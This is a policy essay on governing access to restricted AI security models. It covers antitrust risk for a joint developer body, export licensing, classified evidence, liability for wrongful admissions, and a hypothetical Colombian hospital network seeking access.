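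*Allied Tube* (1988) arose from a vote on an American electrical code. Makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects wiring, feared competition from plastic. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and to attend its annual meeting, where members rejected plastic conduit by 394 votes to 390. A jury awarded a plastic conduit maker $3.8 million in damages, which the law triples. The Supreme Court ruled that the steel makers could not escape liability by claiming they had only tried to influence governments, many of which adopt the code as law.

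If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic ran a joint body that refused a security company access to a restricted model, the company could argue that competitors had shut it out, because developers sell security products themselves. Anthropic's Claude Security, for example, scans code for flaws and suggests repairs. A hospital that was refused access would have a weaker case, since it does not compete with developers.

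The Court also explained in *Allied Tube* that private standards can help competition when experts judge on the merits and the procedure prevents biased members from controlling the result. A lawful body would therefore closely resemble an independent one. Developers would not vote on individual applicants or exchange prices or customer lists. The body would publish its criteria and explain its decisions. The developers could ask the Justice Department beforehand whether it would challenge the arrangement, although a favourable answer would not stop a private lawsuit.

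The body could lower the risk further by making its approvals binding and its refusals advisory. A developer could still admit someone the body had turned down. This would preserve the second chance applicants have now, when a firm that Anthropic rejects can try OpenAI. But advisory refusals would also let a careless developer admit a dangerous user, so refusals for the most powerful tools should bind every developer. A statute could protect these joint refusals from antitrust claims.

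### Export controls and classified evidence

A private body cannot authorise what export law forbids. If the Commerce Department again required a licence for foreign users, as it did in June, a developer would have to comply even if its contract said otherwise. Moving the body to Geneva would not change this, because the company that runs the model would still be American.

The body could instead ask in advance for a licence covering everyone it approved. In June the Commerce Secretary exempted a list of trusted partners, so the department has already let named organisations use a controlled model. Officials could still reject a name, but only in writing and within, say, ten working days. The government would get a vetted list with supporting records and would not have to examine 200,000 applicants itself. If the government still refused, the body could guarantee access only to Americans.

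Secret evidence is harder to deal with. *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 essay by a former White House staff member, complained that even the administration did not seem to know what a developer had to do to get a model released, and that any standard might be secret. An applicant would face the same problem if officials used classified intelligence to object to its application. Leaving these cases to the agencies is also unattractive. Hatheway argues that a review by intelligence staff, under the influence of large technology companies, would be no better than executives' discretion.

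A few panel members with security clearance could examine the evidence. The applicant would get a summary that left out sources and methods, and a cleared lawyer could argue its case, as special advocates do in some British national security hearings. If officials would not show the evidence even to cleared members, the body should record the refusal as the government's decision and publish the number of such refusals each year. The main weakness is that the United States rarely clears foreigners, so the representatives of foreign users could not check the evidence.

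### Liability for a wrong admission

Suppose a verifier approves attackers posing as a hospital, and they use the model to shut down a real hospital. The attackers are responsible, but the victims may never find them and would probably sue the developer, the verifier and the panel. Each of these could blame the others.

*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei's argument, from his November essay, that AI companies should pay for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, with responsibility "apportioned based on fault", and that obeying the rules should not protect them from lawsuits. If liability for access decisions started from the same principle, the verifier would pay if it had skipped a check, and the developer would pay if it had ignored signs of misuse. A developer that had warned against the applicant in writing but had to supply it anyway should pay less, or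 it would have a reason to resist every approval. Courts could treat an approval the way SB 813 treats an audit, as relevant to a case but not decisive.

Verifiers would need insurance, and the body could keep a compensation fund. A $50 surcharge on each of 200,000 applications would raise $10 million, which one serious attack on a hospital could use up. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* objects more fundamentally that insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume money can repair the harm, and that it cannot repair a catastrophe. The only good reply is prevention, by giving fewer users access to the most dangerous capabilities and monitoring them more closely.

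Liability for wrong admissions would also make verifiers too cautious unless they were penalized for wrongful refusals too. When deciding whether to renew a verifier's accreditation, the body could consider how many of the verifier's decisions the panel had reversed.

### A hospital network outside the United States

A hypothetical public network of 12 hospitals in Colombia wants to use a restricted model to look for flaws in its patient records system and in the software that controls its infusion pumps.

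If the developer decides, the network can apply to Anthropic for Defense Access with its registration details and a description of the work. Anthropic aims to answer within two days, so this could be the quickest route. If Anthropic refuses, the network can apply again but may not know what to change. The network also has no published right to an outside review.

Government control could help the Colombian network if American intelligence knew that criminals were already attacking the brand of pump it uses, because officials could then ask for urgent access on its behalf. But no published procedure exists for adding a foreign hospital to the list of trusted partners, and the network's best hope might be for Colombian diplomats to raise the matter in Washington. Under the June order, an American agency helps rural hospitals in the United States get access, so a Kansas hospital with the same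 pumps could have the tool months earlier.

Under independent control, the network applies to an accredited verifier in Bogotá. The verifier confirms the network's registration with the health ministry, identifies the staff who will use the model and checks that the network has permission to test the software. If the verifier refuses because the network's security contractor also works for the armed forces, the network can appeal. The panel might then approve access for the hospitals' own staff but not for the contractor, and the developer would have ten working days to open the accounts. The process might take a month, much longer than a quick approval from Anthropic, but the network would know what had gone wrong and how to fix it.

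American officials could still remove the network from the list, but it would receive a notice that the US government had blocked its access, even if the reasons stayed secret. The network would then know that better paperwork could not help, and could turn to its own government or to a supplier outside the United States.
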